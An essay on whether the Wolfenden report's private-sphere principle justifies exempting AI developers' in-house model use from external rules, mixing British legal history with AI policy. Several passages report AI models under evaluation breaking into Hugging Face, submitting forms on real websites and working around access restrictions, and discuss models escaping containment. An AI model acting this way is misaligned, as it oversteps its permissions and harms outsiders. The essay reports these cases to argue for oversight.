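# The Wolfenden private sphere and whether AI developers' internal deployment should escape external rules

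## The question and the terms it uses

In 1954 the British government asked a committee under Sir John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to review the criminal law on homosexuality and prostitution. Sex between men was then a crime even in private. The committee's 1957 report recommended legalizing it between consenting adults in private, on the ground that some private morality is not the law's business. Ten years later Parliament changed the law for England and Wales along those lines. People have since used the idea of a private sphere, an area of conduct that the criminal law should leave alone, in arguments about pornography, drugs and many other subjects.

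Companies that develop AI often use their newest models in-house weeks or months before any customer sees them, and some models never go on sale. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) reviewed the main American and European rules that lawmakers passed or proposed in 2025 and found that they deal mainly with systems available to outside users. The question here is whether the Wolfenden principle gives a good reason for AI systems that only their developer uses to stay free of external rules. External rules are duties that someone outside the company sets and enforces, such as reporting, inspection, licensing or prohibition.

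### Internal deployment

In-house use of an AI system is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published the paper in April 2025, and most later writing on the subject uses this definition or a similar one.

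The definition depends only on who can use the system, not on how capable the system is, what it does or whom its work affects. A small in-house tool that sorts invoices would count. Stix and colleagues exclude such tools and consider only the most advanced general systems, which lawyers and engineers call frontier models. The argument over external rules is also about those systems.

Other writers define internal deployment slightly differently, and Pistillo (2025) collects several of their definitions in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Meta counts models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", while the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney would still call a model internal if the company gave a few outside experts access. Pistillo uses the term broadly, to cover models that are kept internal temporarily or permanently and whose work ranges from helping one lawyer with a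 memo to running large parts of the company with little human involvement.

Internal deployment differs from both development and external deployment. For Kwon and Casper, an internally deployed system is already doing tasks and producing value for the company, whereas a system in development is not yet doing so. External deployment is broader than public release because it covers any outside user. A model that a developer supplies to a single bank is externally deployed, even if the public never hears of it.

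The last is testing, in which the developer sets the model a task to learn about the model, whereas in internal deployment the developer wants the task done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats the two as separate settings, as its title suggests. In practice they overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of giving staff several snapshots of its model Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during the late stages of training. Stix and colleagues add that developers often discover what a model can do by letting employees use it, which the software industry calls dogfooding.

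The distinction matters more to a lawyer drafting an exemption than to the people an accident affects. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that the accidents of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before any outsider had access to the models. In one of them, in July, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who thinks the law should not cover what happens inside a company would presumably want to exempt testing as well.

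Developers keep models in-house for different lengths of time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for six weeks or more before announcing it.

Employees may also work with a different system from the one customers later get. Kwon and Casper point to "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which developers keep for research that refusals would hinder. An in-house system may also be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do. Stix and colleagues made similar points in 2025 but called them speculative, because so little about in-house practice was public. More information is available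 now, though most of it comes from the developers.

### An unreleased model at work

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered a model the company calls Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was using the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out step by step on its own), alongside Mythos 5, then the top of its range. Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them.

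In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's worth of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's capability, because Anthropic had no reason to give an in-house model the general skills that customers want.

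In mid-2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, was writing its code and generating its data with Model 2, which was not available to the public. The report, as Axios quotes it, expresses less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than earlier reports did in theirs, because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is roughly the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions where much depends on it. For some kinds of misalignment, the *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from internal use than from external use.

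Anthropic has its own rules for how its staff use such a model. The *Risk Report* describes a review before internal deployment and several kinds of monitoring afterwards. It also lists changes that Anthropic had made to its risk thresholds since the previous report, including the threshold for AI research automation, which means using AI systems to design, run or interpret the work that produces later AI systems. The changes may well have been sensible, but a company cannot change an external rule whenever it likes, as it can its own policy.

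### The private-sphere argument

A defender of in-house freedom could reason about Model 2 much as the Wolfenden committee reasoned about the bedroom:

1. The law should leave private conduct alone.
2. Conduct is private when those involved are consenting adults, it takes place out of public view, and it does not injure outsiders.
3. Internal deployment meets these conditions: employees have agreed to work with the system, they use it inside the company, and it does nothing to anyone else.
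4. Therefore external rules should not reach internal deployment.

The argument examined here is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published it in Wolfenden's terms, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any particular company. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research want developers to govern in-house use much more tightly and to share key facts about it with governments. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Opposition to such rules is easier to find in legal texts than among named advocates. Pistillo examines the research exemptions in the EU's AI Act as grounds for excluding in-house systems from the Act, and Montana's Right to Compute Act limits the state's power to restrict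 private computing.

The opening premise is appealing mostly because of the harm principle. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. Neither the person's own good nor other people's disapproval is a sufficient reason. Legal moralism, the rival view, holds that the law may prohibit conduct because society judges it immoral, even if it harms no one in particular.

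A legal moralist would reject the argument's first premise, but one can want external rules for Model 2 without being a moralist. The usual objection to in-house AI is that it might hurt people, and hardly anyone objects that it is indecent. Harm to others is the one ground for interference that Mill allowed. Both sides can therefore accept the harm principle and still disagree about the rest of the argument, so the dispute moves to the third premise.

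The argument also moves from the criminal law to a broader category, "external rules". Wolfenden's committee was discussing the criminal law, which can send people to prison. External rules include much milder requirements, such as a duty to tell a regulator that Model 2 exists. A person could think it deeply wrong to jail an engineer for using an unreleased model and still see nothing wrong with requiring the company to file a report.

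### Three meanings of "private"

The bigger trouble is the word "private", which carries at least three meanings here.

Something can be private because it is out of sight, like a private conversation. It can be private because it is owned privately rather than by the state, like a private road or a private company, whether or not others can see it. Or it can be private because it does not injure outsiders. That last meaning is the closest to Mill's, and it is usually what people mean when they say something is nobody else's business.

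Being out of sight, being privately owned and harming no one are different things, and one is often present without the others. A shop window is privately owned but in full view of the street. A cabinet meeting is out of sight but belongs to the state. Two friends playing chess in a public park injure no one, though they are neither hidden nor on private property. A man who beats his wife at home is out of sight and on his own property, but few people now think this gives him any claim to keep the police away. The same goes for a factory that empties solvent into a stream from behind its own fence.

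AI used only inside a company is hidden from the public. Kwon and Casper list the signals that a released system produces (user reports, outside research, press coverage and attention from competitors) and observe that internal deployment produces none of them. It is doubtful that this helps the case for leaving internal deployment alone. Stix and colleagues, and Toh, use the phrase "behind closed doors" to express concern. The public cannot be offended by a system it cannot see, but this also means that no one outside can notice when the system goes wrong.

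In-house AI is also privately owned for now, but ownership seems to have very little bearing on the risks. Stix and colleagues consider what would happen if a developer merged with a government project or came under partial state control, and they expect many of the same concerns about internal deployment to remain. If state control would not make a misbehaving model safer, it is hard to see why private ownership would.

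The definition of internal deployment doesn't help with the remaining issue, injury to outsiders, because it specifies who has access to a system and not whom the system affects. Kwon and Casper's examples of in-house applications include Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to process every post and video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. The company operates that system itself, but the system affects the network's users. They are outsiders in the sense that matters to Mill, and it is hard to call them consenting participants.

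Sometimes the effects are more direct. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. Still, a website's owner would not consider it private when a stranger's software submits forms on their site.

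The argument is tempting because a listener may not notice that "private" changes meaning from one step to the next, a mistake philosophers call equivocation. "The law should leave private conduct alone" sounds right when "private" means without injury to outsiders. "Internal deployment is private" sounds right when "private" means out of sight and privately owned, since the company is using its own property on its own premises. A listener who accepts both statements may think the conclusion follows, although no one has yet shown that outsiders are safe.

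Treating what is out of sight as harmless to outsiders did less damage in the case before Wolfenden's committee. When the adults involved consented, the remaining injury to outsiders that concerned the committee was largely offence to people who might come across the act in public, so keeping the act out of sight came close to guaranteeing that there was no such injury. But an AI agent with an internet connection can be invisible to everyone outside the company while it is working on a stranger's server.

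The third premise therefore needs evidence about what in-house systems actually do, and the developer holds nearly all of it. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circular problem, in which oversight depends on information that developers can be compelled to disclose only through oversight. A developer that wants to rely on the private-sphere argument would have to let outsiders see enough of its internal deployment to show that it harms no one else.

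## The Wolfenden report of 1957

The government wanted a committee more because of prostitution than because of homosexuality. In the early 1950s many people believed that more women were soliciting on the streets, and newspapers stirred up a panic about it in 1953, the coronation year, as Derry recounts in *The Wolfenden Report, homosexuality and women*. Convictions of men for sex with other men had also risen sharply since the war, and the papers gave heavy coverage to famous defendants such as the actor John Gielgud and Lord Montagu of Beaulieu. Winston Churchill favoured censoring the press, but his Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, reluctantly added homosexuality to the committee's remit instead. Years later, in the House of Lords, Maxwell Fyfe opposed the reform that resulted.

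Those men faced a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for buggery. For other sexual acts between men, which an Act of 1885 called "gross indecency", the maximum was two years, whether the act took place in public or in private. Consent was no defence to any of these offences, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in *Case of Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), when it examined the same rules, which were still in force in Northern Ireland. Sex between women was not a crime.

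In September 1957 the committee recommended legalizing sex in private between consenting men aged 21 or over. Of the thirteen remaining members, only James Adair, a former Scottish prosecutor, disagreed.

The change would have spared few of the men the courts were convicting. Lord Pakenham, a Labour peer, opened a debate on the report that December, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament's debates. He estimated that about 100 of the 2,782 people found guilty of homosexual offences in 1955 were consenting adults acting in private, and the rest would still have been criminals under the committee's proposals.

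### The principle in paragraphs 13, 61 and 62

In *The Enforcement of Morals*, the judge Devlin (1959) quoted the committee's central paragraphs before attacking their reasoning. The paragraphs are short, and the order of their points matters.

In paragraph 13, the committee first set out the purposes of the criminal law in this field. The law should preserve public order and decency, protect the citizen from what is offensive or injurious, and provide safeguards against the exploitation and corruption of others, above all those who are especially vulnerable. The committee then wrote that the law should not intervene in private lives, or press people to live in a particular way, any further than those purposes require. It thus limited the law to these purposes without proposing a zone that the law could not enter.

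In the next paragraph, the committee points out that adultery and fornication were not crimes, although many people thought them sinful. Private homosexual acts were an exception to how English law treated most sexual wrongdoing, and the committee argued in part that nobody had justified the exception.

In paragraph 61, the committee gave the argument it called decisive, which was the importance of individual freedom in matters of private morality. It argued that unless society deliberately sets out to equate crime with sin, there must remain a "realm of private morality and immorality" that is, in the report's famous phrase, "not the law's business". The committee immediately added that this was not to "condone or encourage private immorality". Most of its members seem to have disapproved of the conduct they wanted to legalize.

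Devlin, a critic of the committee's principle, took private immorality in the report to mean "immorality which is not offensive or injurious to the public" in the ways that paragraph 13 describes. On his reading, an act done out of public view falls under paragraph 61 only if it is also harmless to outsiders.

The recommendation, in paragraph 62, sets three conditions: both men must consent, both must be adults, and the act must take place in private. These conditions reflect the concern in paragraph 13 about injury and exploitation. If any condition fails, the ordinary criminal law applies, so a man of 40 who slept with a willing man of 20 would still have committed an offence. Hansard's *Wolfenden Report Part Two* records that Kenneth Robinson, a Labour MP who later moved a motion for reform, told the Commons that the committee used "consent" and "private" in the same sense as for sex between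 a man and a woman. Derry notes that the committee left "private" undefined, and that Parliament gave the word a far narrower meaning in the 1967 Act.

Paragraph 13 lists several kinds of vulnerable people, including those who are young, inexperienced, or weak in body or mind, and those in "a state of special physical, official or economic dependence". A patient depends physically on a nurse, a prisoner depends officially on a warder, and a live-in servant depends on an employer for wages and a bed. (These examples are not the committee's.) All three may be adults of sound mind who say yes, but they could lose a great deal by refusing, so their consent is weaker evidence of what they want.

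The committee wanted the law to provide "sufficient safeguards" for dependent people, which leaves room for many arrangements short of a ban. It did not conclude that a dependent person's consent counts for nothing. Devlin complained that the category could be stretched to cover almost anything, and he had a point, since most adults depend economically on somebody. The limits of the category therefore depend heavily on what counts as "special" dependence.

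### Prostitution and the people who profited from it

The half of the report on prostitution gets less attention today, and it is the better guide to where the committee thought privacy ended.

Selling sex was not in itself illegal in 1957. The committee saw no case for changing that, and in paragraph 224 it repeated that private immorality should not concern the criminal law except in special circumstances. In paragraph 257 it wrote that the law should deal only with activities that disturb public order, offend decency or expose ordinary people to offence or injury, and it considered street soliciting one of these.

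The committee therefore wanted a much harsher law on soliciting. Prosecutors had to prove that a prostitute had annoyed someone, and the committee proposed dropping this requirement. When the Commons debated the report in 1958, R. A. Butler, then Home Secretary, read out the committee's reason, which was that loitering and importuning for prostitution were "self-evidently public nuisances" and the law should deal with them without calling on individual citizens to prove annoyance (Hansard, 1958). It also proposed penalties that rose with each conviction, up to three months in prison for a third offence. Parliament passed the Street Offences Act in 1959, eight years before it acted on the other half of the report.

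The committee also wanted to keep or strengthen the laws against people who made a business out of prostitution: ponces (men who lived on a prostitute's earnings), brothel-keepers, and householders who allowed habitual prostitution on their premises. Its argument that ponces were exploiters was strained, because it had found that the association between prostitute and ponce was mostly "voluntary and operates to mutual advantage". It therefore argued that the ponce exploited the whole relationship between prostitute and customer, and the "human weaknesses" that brought them together. Devlin replied that all sexual immorality exploits human weakness, and that a ponce generally exploits a prostitute no more than an impresario exploits an actress.

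Devlin's reply is hard to answer and the committee argued poorly for its position, but the position itself is clear enough. The committee held that the criminal law should not apply to prostitution as a private agreement between two people, but should apply when a third person made a business of that agreement or when soliciting affected passers-by.

The committee was not always even-handed. Derry observes that the 1959 Act punished women who sold sex but not the men who bought it. The committee presented prostitution as a free choice, though none of its many witnesses had worked as a prostitute. According to Weeks, in *Wolfenden and beyond*, the Act drove women off the streets and led to a huge expansion of massage parlours and call-girl rackets under men's control. The public saw less of the trade, but the women in it were hardly safer. This effect is relevant to any rule triggered by visibility.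 If AI law applied only to released models, developers would have a similar reason to keep troublesome ones for internal use.

### The argument for in-house AI against the report's own conditions

The committee limited its principle in a way that matters for applying it to AI. Paragraph 13 describes the function of the criminal law only "so far as it concerns the subjects of this enquiry", and those subjects were sex between men and prostitution. Pakenham told the Lords that they could leave aside acts such as breaking the speed limit, which are not sinful but "have to be made into crimes". Many safety rules are of this kind, and a driver of good character can still be fined for breaking one.

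The British state of the 1950s regulated many things that people did on their own property. Factory owners had to fence dangerous machinery, even if their workers were willing to go near it. In 1956, while the committee was still at work, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act, which allowed local councils to restrict smoke from household chimneys. A household coal fire is privately owned and out of public view, but other people breathe its smoke. Nothing in paragraphs 13 or 61 is a reason to oppose that Act, which is a much closer precedent for rules on in-house AI than the law on gross indecency is.

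A defender of the developers could answer that a good principle can apply beyond its original subject. Devlin thought the committee's statements, if valid, were general enough to apply to the whole of the criminal law. Pakenham's general version was that the state should presume against interfering with A and B "except when they are doing harm to C", and that a government that wants to interfere must justify it. This would help an AI developer, since a government that proposed to forbid an in-house model would have to justify doing so, but the justification would usually be harm to third parties.

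In the committee's central case, everyone directly affected had agreed to take part. The developer and its staff have agreed to the use of an in-house model, but it may also affect website owners and social-network users who have not. Most of them could not have agreed, because they have never heard of the model.

People rarely consent to the risks that companies impose on them. A chemical works, for example, operates without asking each of its neighbours for permission. But nobody treats it as part of the private sphere, and it must allow inspections.

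The report's history contains an awkward lesson for critics of in-house AI, because opponents of reform also warned of harm to others. Adair warned in his dissent that male lovers "living openly and notoriously" in a district would have a pernicious effect on the young. Butler accepted that conduct that does not injure society is a matter for the individual conscience, but he still refused to legislate. He could not rule out that homosexual groups would draw in men who might otherwise have lived differently, and he thought public opinion was not ready, and both concerns were part of his reason. Fears of this kind helped keep harmless conduct criminal for another decade. A developer might fairly ask why anyone should take worries about an unreleased model more seriously.

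Part of the answer is how the harm would come about. Adair and Butler feared influence, which works through other people's choices, but when a software agent gets into a server without permission, the server's owner makes no choice. The evidence also differs. Robinson told the Commons that Sweden had relaxed its law in 1942 and had noticed no difference since. AI developers, however, have themselves reported that in-house models affected outsiders, though Anthropic judged its own model's effects minimal. Such reports are a good reason to require more information from developers, but they would not alone justify a ban on using unreleased models. The presumption that Pakenham described has some force against such a ban.

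The staff are a harder case. The private-sphere argument treats them as consenting adults, and in a sense they are, but they depend on the developer for their salaries and often for shares in the company. Paragraph 13 gives economic dependence as a reason for safeguards, so the committee would not have considered the staff's agreement to work with a model sufficient to settle the matter.

It is doubtful that this proves much. An engineer whom several rival companies would hire tomorrow is less dependent on an employer than a live-in servant is, and calling that dependence "special" would be a stretch. Junior staff, or people whose visas tie them to one employer, may have less freedom to leave. Employees' dependence matters more for the protection of everyone else. Employees are usually the only people who can notice when an in-house system misbehaves, and they have to raise the problem with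 the company that pays them. They cannot consent on behalf of outsiders, and their dependence makes them an unreliable substitute for an outside check.

The prostitution recommendations don't help the developer much either. A frontier developer uses its models in the course of business, and the committee did not think a business became private because the people in it were willing. The comparison is limited, because a company that writes software with a model is not living on anyone's immoral earnings, and the committee's theory of exploitation was weak even for people who were. The committee's treatment of bystanders applies better, though imperfectly. It was prepared to punish soliciting without proof that any particular person had been annoyed, because it thought the nuisance was obvious to anyone who walked down the street. People outside the company can't observe an in-house model, so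 a legislator would need evidence where the committee relied on common observation.

### A system that never gets out

A developer's best reply is that the model is contained. Suppose a company runs a model on machines with no connection to the outside world, only a few well-informed employees can use it, and it cannot act on anyone else's property. Then there is no C, and on Pakenham's version of the principle the state should presumably leave A and B alone, even if the model is very capable. This reply may well be right for some systems and some uses.

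Treating internal deployment as private first assumes that the containment holds. In the committee's case a closed door was enough, because nothing about the act would spread it beyond the room. A model with advanced hacking abilities might break out. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation. The developer must also be able to tell whether the containment has failed, which is difficult if the model is better than its supervisors at the relevant kind of computing. Restricting the model's access further makes containment more likely to hold, but an agent without access to code, data or networks can do much less work.

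The reply also depends on the model's output staying inside the company. If code that Model 2 writes goes into a product, or data it generates helps train a model that customers use, a fault in Model 2 can reach outsiders even if the containment never fails. To prevent this, the company would have to keep Model 2's output out of everything it sells, which would remove much of the commercial reason for running the model.

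## The Sexual Offences Act 1967 and its definition of "in private"

Parliament took ten years to act on the committee's proposals about sex between men, and then passed a narrower law. The *Sexual Offences Act 1967* became law on 27 July and applied only in England and Wales. *'Age of Consent' for Male Homosexual Acts* (Thorp, 1998), a House of Commons Library paper, finds that MPs and peers disapproved of sex between men as much as before. Those who voted for reform tended to think of gay men as suffering from a disability and did not want to punish them for it. Lord Arran, who sponsored the bill in the Lords, asked the men it freed to show their thanks "by comporting themselves quietly and with dignity". He warned that any "public flaunting" would be distasteful.

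Supporters like Arran offered tolerance only if the conduct stayed out of sight, which helps explain the definition of privacy that Parliament adopted.

### Two men and a closed door

Under section 1(1), a homosexual act in private ceased to be an offence if both men consented and were at least 21. Parliament made this an exception to the old crimes of buggery and gross indecency, which remained in force, so a couple who did not meet every condition were still subject to the old law.

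The committee had chosen 21 because people could make binding contracts at that age. Most members also worried about young men who had just left home for work, study or national service. Thorp quotes their concern that older men won them over with "gifts of money or hospitality". Some members would have preferred 18.

Under section 1(2), a homosexual act did not count as "in private" in two situations. The first was "when more than two persons take part or are present". The second was when it took place in a lavatory open to the public, whether or not they had to pay. Three men who had sex together in a locked bedroom were therefore all committing a crime. So were two men who had sex while a friend was in the room, even if the friend didn't mind.

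The committee had not asked for these exceptions, as the British government acknowledged in *Johnson v. the United Kingdom* (1986), a case before the European Commission of Human Rights. The exceptions were at least clear. A court could count the people present, or establish that the building was a public lavatory, without asking whether anyone outside had seen or suffered anything. But because the court did not have to ask this, the law now punished some conduct that nobody outside could have noticed.

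The Act also assigned the burden of proof. Under section 1(6), the prosecutor had to prove that the sexual act was not private, that someone had not consented, or that someone was under 21. Under section 1(3), a man with a severe mental disability could not legally consent, but the burden was on his partner to prove that he did not know of the disability and had no reason to suspect it.

The Act lowered some maximum penalties and raised others. The maximum for buggery between consenting adults that was still illegal, for example because a third man was present, fell from life imprisonment to two years. The maximum for gross indecency between a man over 21 and a man under 21 rose from two years to five.

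### Hospitals, barracks and merchant ships

Several clauses dealt with closed institutions, and none treated the institution as private. The law already barred male hospital staff and other men responsible for mental patients from having sex with female patients, and section 1(4) extended the ban to male patients. Section 1(5) left the armed forces free to punish homosexual acts under their own disciplinary law, so a soldier could still face a court martial for an act that was legal for civilians.

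Under section 2, it remained a crime for a crew member of a British merchant ship to have sex on board with another man who belonged to the crew of that or any other British merchant ship. A steward who slept with a passenger in a locked cabin could be within the law, but he committed an offence if he slept with a deckhand there.

A ship at sea is about as closed to the public as a workplace can be, but Parliament evidently did not see that as a reason to leave the crew alone. It may have seen it as a reason for extra control, since people who live and work together under orders cannot easily get away from one another. The committee's concern for people in a state of dependence explains the hospital clause well but hardly explains section 2, which applied to two sailors of equal rank. Paragraph 62 of the report had made no exception for ships.

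These rules on soldiers and sailors lasted until 1994. The amended *Sexual Offences Act 1967* dates the repeal of the merchant-ship clause to 3 November of that year. Even then, Thorp notes, the services could discharge a man for a homosexual act, and a shipping company could dismiss a seaman for one.

### People who helped

A third party who made private sex possible could still commit an offence. Under section 4, a man who procured another man to commit buggery with a third man risked two years in prison, even if the act was legal. A man who procured an act of gross indecency with himself committed no offence if the act was lawful. Anyone who knowingly lived on the earnings of a male prostitute faced up to seven years under section 5, and section 6 applied the law on brothels to premises that men used for sex with one another. As in the Wolfenden report's treatment of female prostitution,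 a private agreement between two people did not protect a third person who made a business of it.

The courts then narrowed the reform further. From 1969 prosecutors pursued the underground newspaper *International Times* for printing gay contact advertisements. The charge was conspiracy to corrupt public morals, an old common-law offence that judges had revived a few years earlier. Cocks's *The 'Unlawful' Status of Homosexuality in Britain After Decriminalization* recounts that the newspaper lost its final appeal in 1972. Lord Reid, one of the judges, saw "a material difference" between exempting conduct from criminal penalties and making it "lawful in the full sense". In his view, Parliament had only removed the penalties, which gave nobody a licence to encourage the practice.

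That reading of the Act was ungenerous, and it left gay men free to have lovers but not to advertise for them. But the distinction between not forbidding an activity and exempting everything connected with it is sound in other settings. If a legislature chose not to forbid the in-house use of unreleased models, that choice would not exempt a developer from reporting them, or free the company that rents it computers from duties of its own.

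### How police and courts used the definition

Where neither exception applied, juries had to decide what was private. In R v Reakes (1974), the Court of Appeal approved a trial judge's advice that jurors should consider the time of night, the nature of the place, the lighting, and how likely it was that someone else would come along. This test was sensible for a place like a dark yard, but it could not help three men in a bedroom, because the presence of a third man already meant that the act was not private.

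The law could still cause trouble in a private home, as Martin Johnson found after he invited about 40 gay men to a party at his London flat in October 1982. By his account, a guest he had thrown out for being rude rang the police anonymously in revenge. At about 2.25 in the morning, officers came in through an open door. They found men talking, holding hands and cuddling, and a few undressed or partly dressed in a bedroom. They arrested Johnson and 37 guests, held him until late morning and, he said, questioned him mostly about sex. Two months later, the police dropped the matter after their solicitor warned them of "difficulties of proof". Johnson believed that the publicity had lost him a permanent job.

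Johnson complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases before they could go to the European court. The Commission rejected his complaint about the raid because it had arrived a few days after a six-month deadline. On the two-person rule, it found that Johnson had never claimed to want sex with more than one man present, so the rule did not directly affect his private life. It added that the police could not enter a home without a warrant solely because of a breach of that rule. The police had entered on suspicion that men under 21 were having sex with older men, a more serious offence that did allow entry without a warrant.

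So a rule about what happened in bedrooms was hard to enforce unless the police had another reason to be there, which may be why it seems to have produced few cases. When an MP asked in 1979 how many men the authorities had prosecuted because more than two were present, the Home Office minister replied that the figures were not available (Hansard, 1979). In 1984 an official law-reform committee recommended scrapping the rule except where members of the public were likely to see the act, but Parliament left it in place.

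Recorded offences of indecency between men, taken as a whole, more than doubled in the decade after Parliament legalized part of the conduct, and prosecutions for gross indecency roughly tripled. Walmsley, a Home Office researcher, studied the change for the *Criminal Law Review* of July 1978, and The National Archives' *Articles by Research Unit staff in journals* identifies the government file on his article. The National Archives' *The history of LGBTQ rights in Britain* describes a chart from that file, in which police recorded about 500 offences in 1946, nearly 2,500 in 1956, about 700 around 1966, and about 1,700 by 1976. Cocks reports that prosecutions for homosexual offences in general rose by 80 per cent, from 1,553 in 1966 to 2,798 in 1974.

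Part of the explanation is that few of the cases had ever involved private sex. The Attorney-General told the Commons that police forces had referred only 81 cases of alleged private acts between consenting men to the Director of Public Prosecutions between August 1964 and December 1965 (Hansard, 1966). Parliament had since drawn a clearer line, and Cocks attributes the later increase to police concentrating on what remained illegal, which was sex in public places and sex across the new age limit.

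The later figures also seem to reflect changes in policing more than changes in men's behaviour. According to Hansard (1999), the police recorded 1,127 offences in 1987, 2,022 in 1989 and 1,159 in 1990. Men's behaviour is unlikely to have changed so much and then changed back within a year. Statewatch's *Judicial homophobia* reports that convictions rose by 106 per cent between 1985 and 1989, which the Home Office attributed partly to chief constables deciding to "target" these offences. The campaigner Tatchell's *1967* points out that the 1989 total almost equalled the 2,034 offences of 1954, when all sex between men was illegal.

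Over a longer period the increase was smaller. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2017) cites a House of Lords report that found courts convicted 35,394 men of gross indecency in the thirty years from 1967, against 32,565 in the thirty years before. Convictions for buggery rose far more, from 14,539 to 23,669. But that offence also covered the abuse of boys, and Thorp warns that the official tables do not separate the consensual cases.

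Counts of incidents involving in-house AI will have the same problem. A rising total might mean that models are misbehaving more often, or only that developers have started reading their logs.

### Dudgeon and the right to private life

The old law survived in full in Northern Ireland until a European ruling. Jeff Dudgeon, a gay man living there, complained that the offences of buggery and gross indecency breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The European Commission of Human Rights' *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1980) records his complaint that their existence had caused him "fear and distress". The British government had considered reform but dropped it in 1979, after strong religious opposition and a petition to "Save Ulster from Sodomy" with nearly 70,000 signatures.

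Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference is lawful, serves one of several listed aims, such as protecting health, morals or other people's rights, and is "necessary in a democratic society". In 1981 the court decided that Northern Ireland's law failed the last of these tests. It held that the shock or offence other people might feel at private homosexual acts could not by itself justify criminal penalties "when it is consenting adults alone who are involved".

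Dudgeon's case gave the Wolfenden principle legal force, and the judgment limited it to acts involving "consenting adults alone". Other people might disapprove of those acts but were not otherwise affected by them. The word "alone" matters for AI because a model that submits a form on a stranger's website involves someone who did not agree to take part.

A promise not to enforce such a law did not satisfy the court either. Cyprus argued in 1993 that it had prosecuted nobody for private homosexual acts since the Dudgeon ruling. But its attorney general's policy could change at any time, and private citizens could bring their own prosecutions. The judges found against Cyprus by eight votes to one.

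### A.D.T.: five men and a videotape

The European Court of Human Rights considered the two-person rule in *A.D.T. v. the United Kingdom* (2000). The judges agreed to keep the applicant's name secret.

On the evening of 1 April 1996, police officers with a warrant searched A.D.T.'s home. They took photographs and a list of videotapes, and returned the next day for more material, including tapes. A.D.T. admitted that some of the tapes would show him and up to four other men having sex, mainly oral sex, in his home. All the men were consenting adults. Nobody outside could see them, and there was no violence or injury.

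Prosecutors charged him with gross indecency for the sex on one of the tapes, not for making or distributing it, but the tape was the main evidence against him. He would have committed no offence if he had been at home with one man instead of several. A magistrates' court convicted him that October. In November it gave him a two-year conditional discharge, which meant no punishment unless he offended again, and ordered the destruction of the material the police had seized. His barrister advised him that an appeal was hopeless because the legislation was "clear and mandatory".

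The government defended the conviction by contrasting intimate sex between two men with group sex, which it called "potentially public". It argued that publicity is inevitable when groups of men gather for sex, particularly if someone is filming. It added that the number of participants and the videotape put the activity outside "private life", and that national authorities should in any case have wide discretion to protect morals.

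In paragraph 25, the court considered the tape, the only thing that raised any doubt about whether private life was at stake. Nobody had produced evidence that its contents were likely to become public. A.D.T. had gone to some lengths to hide his sexuality and was still asking for anonymity, so he was most unlikely to publish a film of himself.

The judges gave their main reasoning in paragraph 37. They agreed with the government that the manner in which people carry on sexual activities can "at some point" justify state interference, but they found that A.D.T.'s activities had not reached that point. He had been with "a restricted number of friends", and it was "most unlikely" that others would learn about the activities. The activities were therefore "genuinely 'private'", and the state had little room to interfere. In paragraph 38 the court added that the case raised no public-health considerations.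 All seven judges found a violation of Article 8 and awarded A.D.T. almost £21,000 in damages as well as his costs.

The judges mentioned that the number of men was restricted, but treated this as one of several facts bearing on whether the activity was likely to come to anyone else's attention. Parliament had treated the presence of a third man as conclusive proof that an act was public.

### Consent to injury

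The government had relied on an earlier case, Laskey, Jaggard and Brown v. the United Kingdom (1997). The three applicants had taken part in consensual sadomasochistic sex with a group of men and had made videotapes. English courts convicted them of assault and wounding, although none of the participants had complained. The European court unanimously found no violation. It held that a state may use the criminal law to regulate the infliction of physical harm and may decide, in the first instance, how much harm to allow when the victim consents. Prosecutors could consider potential harm as well as the injuries that had occurred.

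In A.D.T.'s case the court treated Laskey as having decided little about privacy. Britain had accepted in that 1997 case that it was interfering with private life, and the judges had only questioned whether such activities fell entirely within private life. Both cases involved consent, group participation and filming, and the obvious difference was the injury in Laskey.

Mill would probably have had doubts about Laskey, because the men who were hurt had all agreed to it. External rules on AI do not need to go that far, since a government can protect outsiders without deciding what consenting adults may do to themselves. Laskey would matter more for staff if the work itself endangered them, because their agreement to do it would not automatically prevent the state from intervening.

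### Repeal

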